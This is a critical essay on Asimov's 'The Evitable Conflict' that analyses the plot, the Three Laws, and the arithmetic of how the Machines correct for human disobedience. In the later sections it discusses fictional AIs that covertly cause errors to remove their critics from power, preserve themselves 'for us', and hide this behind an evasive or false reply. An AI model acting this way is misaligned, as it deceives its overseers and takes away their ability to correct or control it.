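# The Machines that run the world in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict"

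## The story, its world and the laws its robots obey

"The Evitable Conflict" is a science fiction short story by the American writer Isaac Asimov, set in a world whose economy runs on the advice of four enormous computers, the Machines. In 2052 the Machines start to make small mistakes. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that people are behind the trouble. He takes his theory to Susan Calvin, who has spent her life studying how robots behave, and she eventually tells him that the Machines are making the mistakes on purpose. The story has little action. Byerley and Calvin talk by a fire in New York and go through the records of his four interviews with regional officials.

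*Astounding Science Fiction*, edited by John W. Campbell, published the story in June 1950. Asimov had finished it in October 1949, according to ITTDB's *List of Asimov Fiction*, which takes most of its dates from his memoirs. Most readers since 1950 have probably read it as the last chapter of *I, Robot*. In that book Asimov collected nine of his robot stories and joined them with an interview in which Calvin, retiring at seventy-five, looks back over her career for a reporter. Gnome Press published the book in December 1950 in a first printing of 5,000 copies, and Asimov dedicated it to Campbell, "who godfathered the robots".

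The interview changes the story a little. Calvin tells the reporter in the opening pages that robots are "a cleaner, better breed than we are", so anyone who reads the book in order knows her sympathies before the last chapter. After recounting her talk with Byerley, she tells the reporter that robots now "stand between mankind and destruction", and he adds that she has since died at eighty-two. Asimov wrote the interview for the book, so the magazine's readers presumably never saw this farewell, and their version would have ended a few lines earlier, with Calvin and Byerley still disagreeing. By the book's dates (Calvin was born in 1982), the interview takes place about five years after that talk, and she is still as sure of her explanation.

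### The world of 2052

Earth has one government, a Federation that its four Regions formed in 2044. Byerley, the first World Co-ordinator, is in his second term, and four Vice-Co-ordinators, one for each Region, serve under him. In an earlier story, "Evidence", he is rumoured to be a robot, and Asimov leaves the matter open.

| Region | Population | Capital | Vice-Co-ordinator | Main territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
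| Eastern | 1.7 billion | Shanghai | Ching Hso-lin | China, India, Burma, Indo-China, Indonesia |
| Tropic | 500 million | Capital City, in Nigeria | Lincoln Ngoma | Africa south of the Atlas, most of South America, Mexico and Central America, Arabia, Iran |
| European | 300 million | Geneva | Madame Szegeczowska | Europe without Britain and Russia, the Mediterranean coasts, Argentina, Chile, Uruguay |
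| Northern | 800 million | Ottawa | Hiram Mackenzie | The United States and Canada, the former Soviet Union, Britain, Australia, New Zealand |

The Regions are very unequal, and Byerley later bases his suspicions on the differences between them. Half of humanity lives in the East, on about a seventh of the land, and eats largely yeast. The Region grows some two thousand strains of it in vats and flavours it to taste like beefsteak or milk. The Tropics have 15 per cent of the people and about two fifths of the land. They are clearing jungle and watering desert, and immigration adds more people than births do. Europe is shrinking. Szegeczowska calls it an economic appendage of the North and says that nobody minds, since it has peace. The North is still the richest and strongest Region, but the others are gaining on it, which frightens some Northerners.

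None of the Vice-Co-ordinators seems to have much to do. Ching admits that his post is largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work, and Szegeczowska says that not much is expected of her. The other two are prouder. Ngoma calls the Machine a labour-saving device that the Tropics could do without if they had to, and Mackenzie calls it a tool that still depends on people to find new data and ask the right questions. Their attitude may make no difference in practice, since even Ngoma says that his Region feeds the Machine data, takes its results and follows its instructions.

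Byerley describes the outcome as the end of economic want, with almost no unemployment and no overproduction or famine. The old dispute over who should own the factories no longer matters, because any owner, private or public, would run them as the Machines direct.

The story's title comes from his theory of history ("evitable" is a rare word for "avoidable"). He tells Calvin that each age has had a conflict that everyone took to be inevitable. Europe had to belong either to the Habsburgs or to their French rivals, and then it had to be either Catholic or Protestant. Later the European powers had to settle who would control which parts of the rest of the world. People fought over each of these questions for generations without settling it, and then society changed and nobody cared about the answer. The twentieth century's conflict, over whether to follow Adam Smith or Karl Marx, was more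 dangerous because atomic weapons might have wiped out humanity before the question stopped mattering. Robots and space travel arrived in time to make that question obsolete too.

Calvin remarks that these are not very profound observations, and she has a point, since the scheme is brief and Byerley chooses wars that fit it. But it explains why some surplus steel worries him. In his account, every solved problem has given rise to the next, and humanity built the Machines to break the cycle. If they are failing, even slightly, the cycle may be starting again, and he thinks the next war would be the last.

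### The Three Laws of Robotics

Byerley trusts the Machines, up to the point where the story begins, because they are robots, and Asimov's robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics. Looking back in 1982, Asimov, in *The Complete Robot*, recalled that the robot stories of his youth had shown robots either as menaces or as lovable victims, and that he had drifted towards a duller and more useful idea, the robot as an industrial product that engineers fit with safety features. The Laws are the chief safety feature. He first set them out in full in the story "Runaround" in 1942. Asimov (1969), in *Feminine Intuition*, printed them again at the head of the story, and in paraphrase they run as follows:

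1. A robot may not hurt a human being, and it may not stand by and let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey the orders that people give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as this conflicts with neither the First Law nor the Second.

The ranking of the laws is important because it determines which one a robot follows when they conflict. Suppose (the example is not Asimov's) that the owner of a burning house tells a robot to go in and fetch a painting. The robot goes in, though the fire may destroy it, because obedience ranks above self-protection. If the owner instead tells it to wait on the lawn while a child is still upstairs, it goes in anyway, because the child's safety ranks above the order. The second half of the First Law requires this by forbidding a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. If the First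 Law only banned hurting people, the robot could wait on the lawn without breaking it.

In the stories, the Laws are part of how a robot's brain works, and the robot cannot set them aside. The brain is a spongy globe of platinum and iridium, about the size of a human brain. Asimov calls it "positronic", a word he took from physics and left mostly unexplained. In "Robbie", the first story in *I, Robot*, a father who has bought a robot nursemaid assures his wife that it would stop working completely long before enough went wrong to alter the First Law. He says any other outcome is mathematically impossible.

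The stories mostly support him. The trouble in them tends to come from robots that obey the Laws but behave in ways their makers did not foresee. In "Liar!" (1941), for instance, a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. Calvin's profession, which Asimov calls robopsychology, is to work out what a robot has done and which Law made it do so. As a student she learned to design, on paper, positronic brains whose responses to a given stimulus she could accurately predict.

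### The Machines

The Machines are robots without bodies. Byerley calls them "the vastest conglomeration of calculating circuits ever invented" and adds that the First Law binds them like any other robot. Each of the four serves one Region. The Eastern Machine predicts which strains of yeast people will want and what each strain needs to grow. It also works out where to put factories so that no district is too far from its suppliers and no two factories ruin each other by competing. The Tropic Machine estimates how much labour each of the big construction projects can count on.

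Each of the four Machines also uses the results of the other three as data and treats them as correct. Calvin sees early on that if one Machine goes wrong, the others will build on its false answers and go wrong as well, so the imperfect results Byerley is investigating in all four Regions need not come from four separate faults.

The Machines only give advice. Byerley says they have no way to make anyone follow their answers. Managers follow the answers because they have learned from experience that they do better that way. Ching says the Eastern Machine began serious work about ten years earlier, so the habit is slightly older than the Federation.

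When Byerley asked Vincent Silver to have his staff check whether the Machines were working properly, Silver said that no human being could. Silver is the Director of Research at U.S. Robots, the company that makes positronic brains, and he explained how the Machines were designed. A team of mathematicians spent several years working out a positronic brain that could do calculations like their own. They used that brain to calculate a more complicated one, then used the second to calculate a third that was more complicated still. The Machines came out of the tenth such step, so people did the mathematics for only the first brain in the series.

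This puts Calvin's own skill out of date, at least in the form in which she learned it, because nobody could draw a Machine on paper and work out its responses. She says that perhaps roboticists as a whole should now die, since they can no longer understand what they have made. Byerley is more cautious. He says the Machines have passed beyond detailed human control only in their own province, collecting a vast amount of data and analysing the relations within it, and are not the super-brains of the Sunday papers.

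Silver says that nobody can check the Machines, yet he also says that they correct themselves and that an error in their circuits would violate the laws of nature. His confidence must therefore come from the theory of their design, because no one has inspected them. No character challenges him on this. Byerley accepts that the Machines are sound and examines the data that go in, the answers that come out and what people do with those answers.

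### The plot

Byerley tells Calvin that the world economy has gone slightly wrong, with surplus steel in one place and a late canal in another. Silver has assured him that the Machines are not to blame. Byerley returned the steel figures to a Machine and asked it to explain the discrepancy, and it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." He has since toured the four Regions, where every Vice-Co-ordinator played down the problem. He now believes that the Machines receive correct data and give correct answers, but that members of the Society for Humanity are ignoring those answers to discredit them. The Society is a small association of powerful people, mostly Northerners, who want to be rid of the Machines. Byerley intends to outlaw it and bar its members from responsible posts. Calvin tells him that this won't work. She argues that a Machine learns how far each executive tends to disobey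 and slants its next answer so that his disobedience produces the right result. If so, disobedience cannot have caused the errors, and the Machines must have intended them. They serve all people at once, so they obey the First Law with "humanity" in place of "a human being". Losing the Machines would harm humanity more than anything else now likely to happen, so they are easing their enemies out of positions of influence while doing each of them as little harm as they can. They will not explain themselves, because the explanation would harm people by making them unhappy. Byerley protests that the Society is therefore right and humankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war, which the Machines at least understand. Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin thinks it may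 be wonderful, since from now on every conflict can be avoided and only the Machines are inevitable. The story ends with Byerley's plan untried and Calvin's explanation unconfirmed.

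## The errors and Byerley's case for sabotage

Byerley gives Calvin four examples of errors and says there are more. World Steel has overproduced by 20,000 long tons. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have been producing too little since the spring, and in China the Tientsin hydroponics plant, which grows food in vats, is laying men off. A fifth case, the bankruptcy of an iodine plant, comes up during his tour of the Regions. He admits that none of this is serious in itself. Mining experts can go to Almaden if things get worse there, and Java or Ceylon can use any engineers Tientsin doesn't need. The errors trouble him only because the Machines are supposed to prevent them.

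### The five cases

Asimov tells least about the steel, although it is the case that Byerley took back to a Machine for an explanation. No official discusses it with him on the tour, and nobody says which mills made the extra steel or who lost money by it. Byerley says that it would not fill more than a few days of world demand, and even this makes it sound bigger than it can be. If it lasted three days, the world's 3.3 billion people would each be using about three quarters of a kilogram of steel a year. At a still very modest ten kilograms each, they would get through the surplus in under six hours. (The arithmetic is not Asimov's.)

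The canal was on schedule until six months before Byerley's visit. Ngoma, the Vice-Co-ordinator of the Tropics, first blames the delay on a labour shortage, which the Machine had estimated slightly wrongly. He then recalls that workers were once scarce somewhere in Mexico because there were too few women nearby, and that apparently nobody had thought to give the Machine any data about sex. Only then does he remember the cave-in, which killed nobody as far as he recalls but caused a scandal. The engineer in charge, Francisco Villafranca, got the blame. Staff put his original data and assumptions through the Machine again and got different answers from those he had used, which didn't allow for the effect of heavy rain on the shape of the cut. Villafranca protested that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. Ngoma's people offered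 him a lower post and he resigned. Ngoma doesn't take the protest seriously, since Villafranca "wasn't going to blame himself", but he is telling all this from memory because he can't find the file.

The mines at Almaden belong to Consolidated Cinnabar, a Northern company with its headquarters at Nikolaev, in the former Soviet Union. Szegeczowska, the European Vice-Co-ordinator, wonders whether its directors consulted the Machine. They told her a month earlier that they had, and she admits she has no evidence against them, but she wouldn't take a Northerner's word for it. She tells Byerley, a Northerner himself, that she has noticed for some time that his people lack faith in the Machine. The company is now selling out to a group of Spaniards. She is glad, partly because Northern ownership was humiliating and partly because she trusts Europeans to follow the Machine's advice. She is sure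 there will be no more trouble, at least at Almaden.

The Tientsin works has closed several of its vats over the past few months, and a few thousand workers have lost their jobs. Ching, who runs the East, says that this is temporary and that men who don't want other work are going to a new plant at Colombo. He explains at length that the East's two thousand strains of yeast need different foods, that new strains arrive every month and tastes change, and that the Machine has to foresee all of it. But he never says which strain fell out of favour or what the Machine got wrong at Tientsin.

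Ching brings up the iodine plant himself, as a curiosity. Rama Vrasayana ran a works that evaporated brine to get iodine, which people need but yeast doesn't. Another plant opened in the same city with a more efficient process, and Vrasayana's failed. Ching understands why the Machine permitted the new plant, since the process is spreading, but he is surprised that it never warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge. Keeping factories from ruining each other is one of the Machine's main tasks. Vrasayana now works as an engineer at the rival plant, with less pay and less responsibility. His workers quickly found other jobs, and the old building has some new use that Ching can't recall. When asked, Ching says he has no other complaints.

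### Ching's waste figures

Ching also defends the Machine by saying that waste in the East over the past year, from failures of both supply and demand, came to less than a tenth of one per cent of turnover. Byerley replies that in the Machine's first years the figure was nearer a thousandth of one per cent. The share has therefore risen by up to a hundredfold. Ching answers that the Machine has helped the East expand its old yeast industry twentyfold in the past decade, and that more complications can be expected to bring more imperfections.

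Growth alone can't explain the higher figure, because both figures are shares of turnover. If the industry had grown twentyfold and the Machine had run it as well as before, waste would also have grown twentyfold, and its share of turnover would still be 0.001 per cent. If total turnover grew as fast as the yeast industry, and the share really has risen a hundredfold, the East now wastes about 2,000 times as much as before.

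Ching's explanation depends on how much harder the work became as the industry grew. If the share of waste had risen in step with the size of the industry, it would now be 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the limit he gives. But complications can multiply faster than the things that cause them. Suppose the East began with 100 strains of yeast, a number not given in the story, and the difficulty lies in how the strains compete for customers and ingredients. A hundred strains make 4,950 pairs, while two thousand make nearly two million, about 400 times as many. If the share of waste had followed the number of pairs, it would now be 0.4 per cent, and Ching could fairly boast that the Machine had kept it to a quarter of that.

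So growing complexity may explain the rise in waste. The figures for the years in between would help to test this, but neither man mentions them. Growing complexity should have raised waste gradually over the ten years, so a jump in the last year would need another cause. The troubles elsewhere are certainly recent. Almaden's output has been low only since the spring, the canal fell behind within the last six months, and Szegeczowska mentions irregularities in the last few months.

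Ching doesn't seem quite satisfied with his own argument, either. He interrupts it to discuss Vrasayana, a case that is hard to blame on complexity, because a system that can predict fashions in yeast should have detected two iodine plants in the same city.

### What Byerley rules out

Byerley starts his tour with a different theory. He assumes that the Machines cannot be in error and concludes that somebody must be giving them wrong data. In Ottawa, Mackenzie, the Northern Vice-Co-ordinator, persuades him to drop this theory, and Byerley comes home with an argument by elimination.

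A Machine takes in data, calculates an answer and gives it to a person, who acts on it. If the result is bad, the data were wrong, the calculation was wrong, or the person did not follow the answer. Byerley relies on the word of Silver, the research director at U.S. Robots, to rule out a wrong calculation, and on Mackenzie's word to rule out wrong data.

Mackenzie has some technical training and thinks it a pity that the other three Vice-Co-ordinators have none. He says that people and mechanical devices check all data before it reaches the Machine, but because people take bribes and devices break, he relies instead on the Machine's own test. It checks whether a fact contradicts all the other known facts, which Mackenzie considers the only way to recognise a wrong one. If someone ordered the Machine to plan farming on the basis of an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa,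 it would give no answer, because years of other data make such a July all but impossible. A forger would therefore have to supply a whole set of false facts that agreed with one another. The set would also have to be either wrong too subtly for the Machine to detect, which Mackenzie thinks is beyond human ability, or outside the Machine's experience, which he thinks is nearly as hard and getting harder.

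To take an example that is not Asimov's, someone who wanted the Machine to order too much steel might invent an order for rails. But the Machine also has data on land, coal and wages, so he would have to invent a railway, the land for it and the workers to build it, and then explain why shops along the route were selling no more food than before. Mackenzie's account also helps Byerley in another way. The Machine refuses to answer when it detects a false fact. In the story's steel case, at least, it gave an answer, and the outcome didn't match it.

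The remaining possible source of the errors is the people who receive the answers. Since the Machines can only advise, a manager can ignore a correct answer, and Byerley concludes that somebody is doing so. The argument is good as far as it goes, because it requires no prior suspicion of anybody and rests on two expert opinions and a fact about the Machines that nobody in the story disputes.

Byerley's list of possibilities is too short. A Machine that works perfectly and receives only true data can still be wrong if some data are missing. Ngoma has just described a labour shortage that nobody foresaw because the Machine had no data about sex. Mackenzie makes the same point about cotton buyers, who grade cotton by touch in a way that no one can put into numbers, and he suggests that better questions from people might have prevented the present troubles. Yet when Byerley sums up these conversations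 for Calvin, he reports only that the Machines cannot be fed false data. He also leaves out chance. Even the best possible forecast of rainfall is sometimes wrong, and a wrong forecast could disrupt work on a half-dug canal.

Mackenzie's test has a weakness, because it catches unlikely facts even when they are true. If dust from a huge volcanic eruption really did cool an Iowa summer to 57 degrees, the Machine would presumably reject the true figure and the farmers would get no plan. Mackenzie doesn't consider this. Silver gives an assurance that the circuits don't fail. Byerley takes this to mean that a sound Machine always aims at the result its users asked for, a further assumption that Calvin will attack.

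### The North and the Society

Byerley could answer that errors caused by missing data or bad luck should affect anyone, but these have affected members of one small society. Before he discusses the members, he asks who would want the Machines to fail. He says that no group can seize more power at everyone else's expense while the Machines run the economy. If the public lost faith in the Machines and abandoned them, the law of the jungle would return, and some people might expect to benefit.

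Byerley suspects each of the four Regions in turn. The East has half of humanity and the Tropics have more than half of the Earth's resources, so either might think itself the natural ruler of the world, and the North has humiliated both. Europe once ruled the world and hasn't forgotten it. But Byerley thinks the East and the Tropics are growing too fast at home to have energy for military adventures, and Europe has little military strength. That leaves the North, which is losing the lead it has held for nearly a century. Byerley says the Tropics may soon be at the front of civilisation for the first time since the Pharaohs.

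A declining power plausibly has more reason to upset the present order than powers rising under it, but this argument doesn't fit the suspected sabotage well. Byerley clears the East and the Tropics because they are too busy for war, yet ignoring a few of a Machine's answers doesn't require an army, or even the backing of a Region. A handful of discontented managers could do it anywhere, and Vrasayana's plant was in the East.

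His real suspects are in fact a handful of managers. The Society for Humanity grew out of the Fundamentalists, an older movement that had kept U.S. Robots from using positronic robots because they would compete unfairly with human labour. Ngoma calls its members harmless crackpots, and Mackenzie says they would have opposed mathematics, or the art of writing, if they had lived at the right time. Byerley takes them more seriously because of the posts they hold. They are factory heads and directors of industrial and agricultural combines, and they hate being what they call "the Machine's office-boy". Most people who dislike the Machines can only complain about them, but the head of a steel company can put an answer in a drawer and do something else. Byerley has therefore checked the people behind the errors for membership, with these results:

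| Case | Reported link with the Society |
|---|---|
| World Steel | Five of the directors are members |
| Mexican Canal | Villafranca was a member and attended its annual conference in New York |
| Almaden mines | At least one of the men concerned at Consolidated Cinnabar was a member, and the investigation of its books is not finished |
| Iodine plant | Vrasayana was a member |
| Tientsin layoffs | None |

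"It hangs together," Byerley tells Calvin, and links to the Society in four of the five cases are striking for a group with so few members. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, makes the pattern neater than it is by writing that every error has some connection with the Northern Region and ends in a loss for the Society's executives and their firms. But at Tientsin the only people known to have lost anything are workers in the East. Deseret News (2026) is more careful, saying that the errors affect people and companies associated with the Society more than others. Byerley himself names Tientsin among the troubles at the start of the evening but leaves it out when he comes to the Society's members. He also doesn't say how many directors World Steel has, or how many thriving companies also have members on their boards.

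Even if everyone involved belonged to the Society for Humanity, that would not show that anybody had disobeyed. Byerley's theory requires that someone received a correct answer and ignored it, and he can't show this in any of the five cases. Szegeczowska has only a suspicion about Almaden. Villafranca says he did exactly what the Machine told him, and the evidence against him is the answer the same Machine gave after the cave-in. Ching says Vrasayana received no warning, in which case he had none to ignore.

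The steel case would have been the easiest to settle. Byerley had both the Machine's original answer and the record of what happened afterwards, since he fed them back to the Machine. Comparing two numbers could have shown whether the directors had produced more than the answer called for, but Byerley never mentions anyone doing this.

Calvin also objects that the Society's members have all done badly out of the errors. Byerley replies that this is natural, since anyone who disobeys the Machines gets poorer results, and that the members accept these losses now because they expect to gain in the confusion later. This is consistent, but it makes them odd conspirators. He has just described them as ambitious men who want to decide things for themselves, yet on his theory Vrasayana has given up a factory, Villafranca a career and Consolidated Cinnabar its mines, and the public has barely noticed.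 Each of them has also lost the position from which they could have done more damage.

### The ban and the oath

None of this makes Byerley hesitate, and he says there is no time to lose. He plans to outlaw the Society, dismiss its members from their posts, and require every applicant for an executive or technical job to sign an oath that they do not belong to it. He concedes that this means "a certain surrender of basic civil liberties" and is about to say that the Congress will agree when Calvin interrupts to say it won't work.

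Calvin's reason for doubting the plan has to do with the Machines, but the plan looks doubtful even if Byerley is right about the sabotage. It punishes people for belonging to the Society, whether or not they have ever ignored an answer, presumably because membership is all he has been able to establish. A new chemist at Tientsin would have to sign an oath because of what Byerley believes some steel directors did, while an executive who ignored the Machine out of vanity but never joined the Society would keep his job. The oath would also do little to stop a determined saboteur, since a man willing to ruin his own factory would probably sign it falsely. Byerley could instead have required executives to keep the answers they receive and report what they did with them. Those records would have shown him whether anyone was disobeying the Machines, and who, regardless of membership.

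Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, sets the story's world government against the United Nations, founded in 1945. Asimov wrote the story during the years of the American loyalty oaths. According to Pseudopodium's *Shooting Rats in a Barrel*, most American institutions, including the government, the unions, the universities and even the American Civil Liberties Union, declared Communists unwelcome between 1947 and 1950. The dates can't show whether Asimov was thinking of this when he wrote Byerley's oath. In March 1950, less than three months before the story came out, The Harvard Crimson opposed the Mundt bill, a proposed law aimed at Communists, arguing that it lumped actual subversives together with idealistic radicals and people who had joined left-wing groups for all sorts of reasons.

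## Calvin's case that the Machines err on purpose

Calvin doesn't expect to be much help to Byerley. Early in the evening she tells him that she explains robots by how the Three Laws interact in their brains, and that the Machines are too specialised for this because they have no personality, which leaves the Laws little room to interact. The explanation she eventually gives needs only the First Law and starts from what a Machine can learn about the people who disobey it.

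Calvin accepts Byerley's view that the Machines calculate correctly and that nobody can feed them false data. But she denies that executives can spoil the results by ignoring the Machines' answers.

### How a Machine allows for disobedience

Calvin argues that whatever an executive does with a Machine's answer becomes part of the data for the next problem. If he departs from the answer, the Machine can work out how far and in which direction. It then biases its next answer just enough that his disobedience brings him to the right result. Byerley objects that she is guessing, and she agrees, but says her guess is based on a lifetime's experience with robots.

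Suppose that the manager of a steel mill always makes 10 per cent less than the Machine tells him to (neither he nor any of the figures below are Asimov's). The Machine asks for 900 tons and he makes 810. The next time it wants 900 tons from him, it asks for 1,000. He takes off his usual tenth and makes 900. The general rule is:

instruction = target / (1 − shortfall)

The shortfall is the fraction by which he undershoots, so here the Machine divides 900 by 0.9. Adding 10 per cent to the target wouldn't be enough, because he would cut a tenth from 990 and make 891 tons. If he cut a fifth, the Machine would have to ask for 1,125 tons. The rule also works for a manager who makes 5 per cent too much. His shortfall is −0.05, so the Machine asks him for about 857 tons.

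The manager can't easily hide what he is doing. If he reported 900 tons after making only 810, he would be giving the Machine false data, and the missing 90 tons wouldn't turn up in any warehouse or on any train. Mackenzie's point about consistent data also supports Calvin's case.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) has since examined a similar problem, in which people follow an algorithm's advice only some of the time and otherwise do what they did before. Designers usually choose the advice as if everyone will follow it. The paper proves that this can leave users worse off than no advice at all. For example, a doctor might start an unfamiliar treatment because the algorithm recommends it, then fall back on old habits when managing the patient. Designers can instead compute the advice that works best given how often people follow it. In one simulation,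 a machine's operator never repaired it unless advised to, and advice that ignored this habit lost up to 13 per cent of the achievable return.

Disobedience of this kind needs a different correction. A second steel manager might make 600 tons if left alone, and move three quarters of the way from there to whatever the Machine asks. Told to make 1,000 tons, he would make 900, like the first manager. If the Machine asked each of them for 1,500, the first would make 1,350 and the second 1,275. The Machine would have to observe how a manager responds to several different instructions before it could correct for him reliably. It would also learn nothing when it asked for what he was going to make anyway, a difficulty that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet raise about learning from past behaviour. The Eastern Machine, at least, has had about ten years to learn.

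A version of the correction has worked modestly in practice. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. The researchers built a new algorithm that predicted when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instruction in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. For the packages it targeted, the new algorithm cut switching from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. Calvin claims far more for the Machines, which should get the right result even when the executive disobeys.

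### When the correction fails

The rule breaks down if the shortfall is 100 per cent, since the Machine would have to divide by zero. Nor can any instruction change what a manager does if he ignores instructions. But if he reliably makes 810 tons, the Machine can get the other 90 from another mill. Calvin doesn't mention this, but it strengthens her case, because a Machine that advises a whole Region can work around a stubborn man as long as it can predict him.

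Unpredictable managers are harder to deal with, though the errors of a large number of them partly cancel out. If a hundred mills each aim at 900 tons and each misses by about 90, at random and in either direction, the total will typically be off by about 900 tons in 90,000. If they all fall short by 90 tons in the same month, the total is 9,000 tons short. Byerley fears something like the second case, in which the Society's members refuse the Machines' decisions together.

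The correction can also go wrong when a manager changes his habits. If the manager who always cut a tenth decides to obey an instruction to make 1,000 tons, he produces 100 tons too many. A saboteur could do this deliberately by falling short for a year, so that the Machine began to correct for it, and then doing exactly as he was told. The surplus would then match the Machine's own recorded answer.

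Real managers have had reasons to control what planners learned about them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, Soviet planners set each year's output target according to how far an enterprise had beaten the last one, and managers earned a bonus worth 40 to 60 per cent of their monthly salary for meeting the target. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, re-examines the conventional view that managers in this position produce less than they could to hide their capacity.

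The Machine would have a harder problem if a manager worked out the rule. Told to make 1,000 tons, he would realise that the true target was 900 and make 10 per cent less than that, which is 810 again. The Machine could raise its figure to 1,111, but this would work only until he figured that out too. If he could always infer the true target, he would always make a tenth less, and no instruction would get 900 tons out of him.

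Economists have run into a similar difficulty with public forecasts, since people who believe a forecast act on it and can change the outcome. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that people may come to trust advice more or less as they observe it. They suspect that finding the best advice while the advice is changing people's behaviour would be intractable for problems as complex as theirs. They offer some protection for simpler cases. If all that is known is that people follow the algorithm between, say, 60 and 90 per cent of the time, it can guard against the worst outcome by planning for 60.

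Calvin doesn't discuss this, but she could fairly reply that a change in a manager's habits should cause only a brief error, because the Machine would have new data on him by the next problem. The mines at Almaden, however, have produced too little since the spring. A steady shortfall is the easiest kind to learn and correct, so if the directors were causing it by disobedience, the Machine should have allowed for it long ago.

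### From correction to intention

Byerley asks Calvin what is wrong if the Machines and their data are correct and nobody can disobey them. She answers, "Nothing is wrong!" If nothing has made the Machines miss their targets, the surplus steel and the late canal must have been their targets. Byerley had not considered this because he assumed a sound Machine would aim at the result its users wanted.

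The correction that prevents errors also gives a Machine the means to cause them. Take the first steel manager again, who always makes 10 per cent less than the Machine tells him to, and suppose that his customers need 900 tons:

| The Machine asks for | He makes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tons | 900 tons | His customers get what they need |
| 900 tons | 810 tons | 90 tons too few |
| 1,100 tons | 990 tons | 90 tons too many |

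The manager always makes less than the Machine asks for, so the Machine decides whether he succeeds by choosing how much to ask for. A neater way to ruin him would be to ask for 900 tons, exactly what his customers needed. The records would show that the Machine had asked for the right amount and he had made less, so his employers would blame him, and he really would have disobeyed. The Machine would only have stopped correcting for his disobedience. A surplus is harder to blame on him, because he made less than the Machine asked for and there was still too much. To ruin a manager who always obeys, the Machine would have to give him a wrong answer, which anyone could detect by comparing it with the need.

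Calvin also gives the Machines a motive. In her view, they serve humanity as a whole and so follow the First Law restated for humanity. She suggests that economic dislocations harm humanity most, and Byerley agrees. When she asks what is most likely to cause them in future, he answers, unwillingly, that it is the destruction of the Machines. She concludes that the Machines' first care is to preserve themselves, "for us", and that they do so by getting rid of the few people who threaten them. Byerley had accused the Society of rocking the boat, but Calvin replies that the Machine is shaking it, very slightly, to dislodge a few people clinging to the side.

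### What the Society's members lose

Calvin then runs through Byerley's suspects. She is very brief, but the details he brought back from his tour fit her account quite well.

Rama Vrasayana lost his iodine works and took a job where he can do no harm. The Machine didn't need to tell him anything false. It only had to not warn him about a rival plant, an omission that surprised Ching, and that plant was probably good for the East anyway. Calvin stresses that Vrasayana isn't badly hurt and can still earn a living.

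Consolidated Cinnabar is losing control of the Almaden mines. If Calvin is right, its directors may have told Szegeczowska the truth when they said they had consulted the Machine. Szegeczowska mentions the sale of the mines just after saying that recent economic troubles have made the Spanish province restive. The company gives up one property, and the mines pass from owners who may distrust the Machine to owners who probably won't.

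Francisco Villafranca is no longer in charge of an important project. His protest that the Machine had first given him a different answer sounds like an excuse on Byerley's theory, but on Calvin's it could be true. The Machine could have left the rain out of the answer it gave him and put it back when his superiors checked, though Calvin doesn't discuss this. Villafranca resigned, but he could have kept working, since his superiors thought there was reasonable doubt and had been satisfied with his earlier work. Asimov doesn't say what he did afterward.

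Calvin says the directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry, "or will". Nothing Byerley has told her shows this, so she seems to be extending the pattern from the other cases. She doesn't mention Tientsin.

In the first three cases, a person or company that was in a position to ignore the Machine has lost that position. Byerley thinks these losses result from sabotage, while Calvin thinks the Machines err in order to cause them. Her theory also explains why the losses are so small. A Machine, she says, can't harm a person "more than minimally", and then only to save a greater number, so it stops once the person has lost that position.

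### "The matter admits of no explanation"

Her other evidence is the reply Byerley received when he asked a Machine, in the strictest secrecy, about the surplus steel. Silver had suggested two interpretations. The Machine might not have had enough data for a definite answer, although he admitted that this was unlikely. The reply would also be an odd way to ask for more data. Or the data might imply that the Machine could harm a human being, in which case the First Law would prevent it from admitting that it had an answer. Silver then advised Byerley to see Calvin.

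Calvin agrees with Silver that the First Law is behind the reply, but she thinks the harm would come from the explanation itself. She reads the reply as a refusal to admit any explanation, since the Machine didn't say that there was none or that it couldn't find one. If she is right, an explanation would reveal that the Machines are directing humanity's future in response to the world situation and human psychology as a whole, not just answering the questions people put to them. Learning this might make people unhappy and hurt their pride.

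The Machine's reply that the matter "admits of no explanation" supports Calvin's theory less than she thinks. In ordinary English, the phrase means that nobody can explain the matter, but Calvin treats "admits of" as if it were "admits", in the sense of owning up. If the reply has its ordinary meaning and her theory is correct, the Machine told Byerley something false, because there was an explanation and the Machine knew it.

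A false reply would still be in character for one of Asimov's robots. Herbie, the mind-reading robot in "Liar!", lied to Calvin to spare her feelings. The study guide Shmoop likens the Machines to an improved Herbie that considers all of humanity and the long term. At the end of "Evidence", the story before this one in *I, Robot*, Calvin told Byerley that a robot would make the best possible ruler, and that it would leave after a decent term because it would hurt people to find out that a robot had ruled them. So when she hears the Machine's reply, she already believes that a robot in power would hide the fact out of kindness.

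A Machine would also have a practical reason for silence, which Calvin doesn't mention. The correction for disobedience works best on people who don't know about it. If the Machines explained how they use an executive's habits for their own ends, every member of the Society could work out the true targets and miss them on purpose.

Byerley could have tried to find out which interpretation was right by asking the Machine again, but he doesn't mention doing so. If the Machine was short of data, more data should have produced a better answer. If Silver's second interpretation was right, a question that didn't imply harm to anyone might have got a better answer. If Calvin is right, neither more data nor a different question would have worked.

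### Calvin's prediction

As soon as Byerley describes the ban and the oath, Calvin tells him that he will be "hampered at every turn" and will find his plan impossible to carry out. The only reason she gives then is that he is acting on a false premise. She doesn't explain how he will be hampered until near the end of the conversation, when she says that the Machines will use their "absolute control of our economy" to deal with anyone who tries to stop them, as they are doing with the Society.

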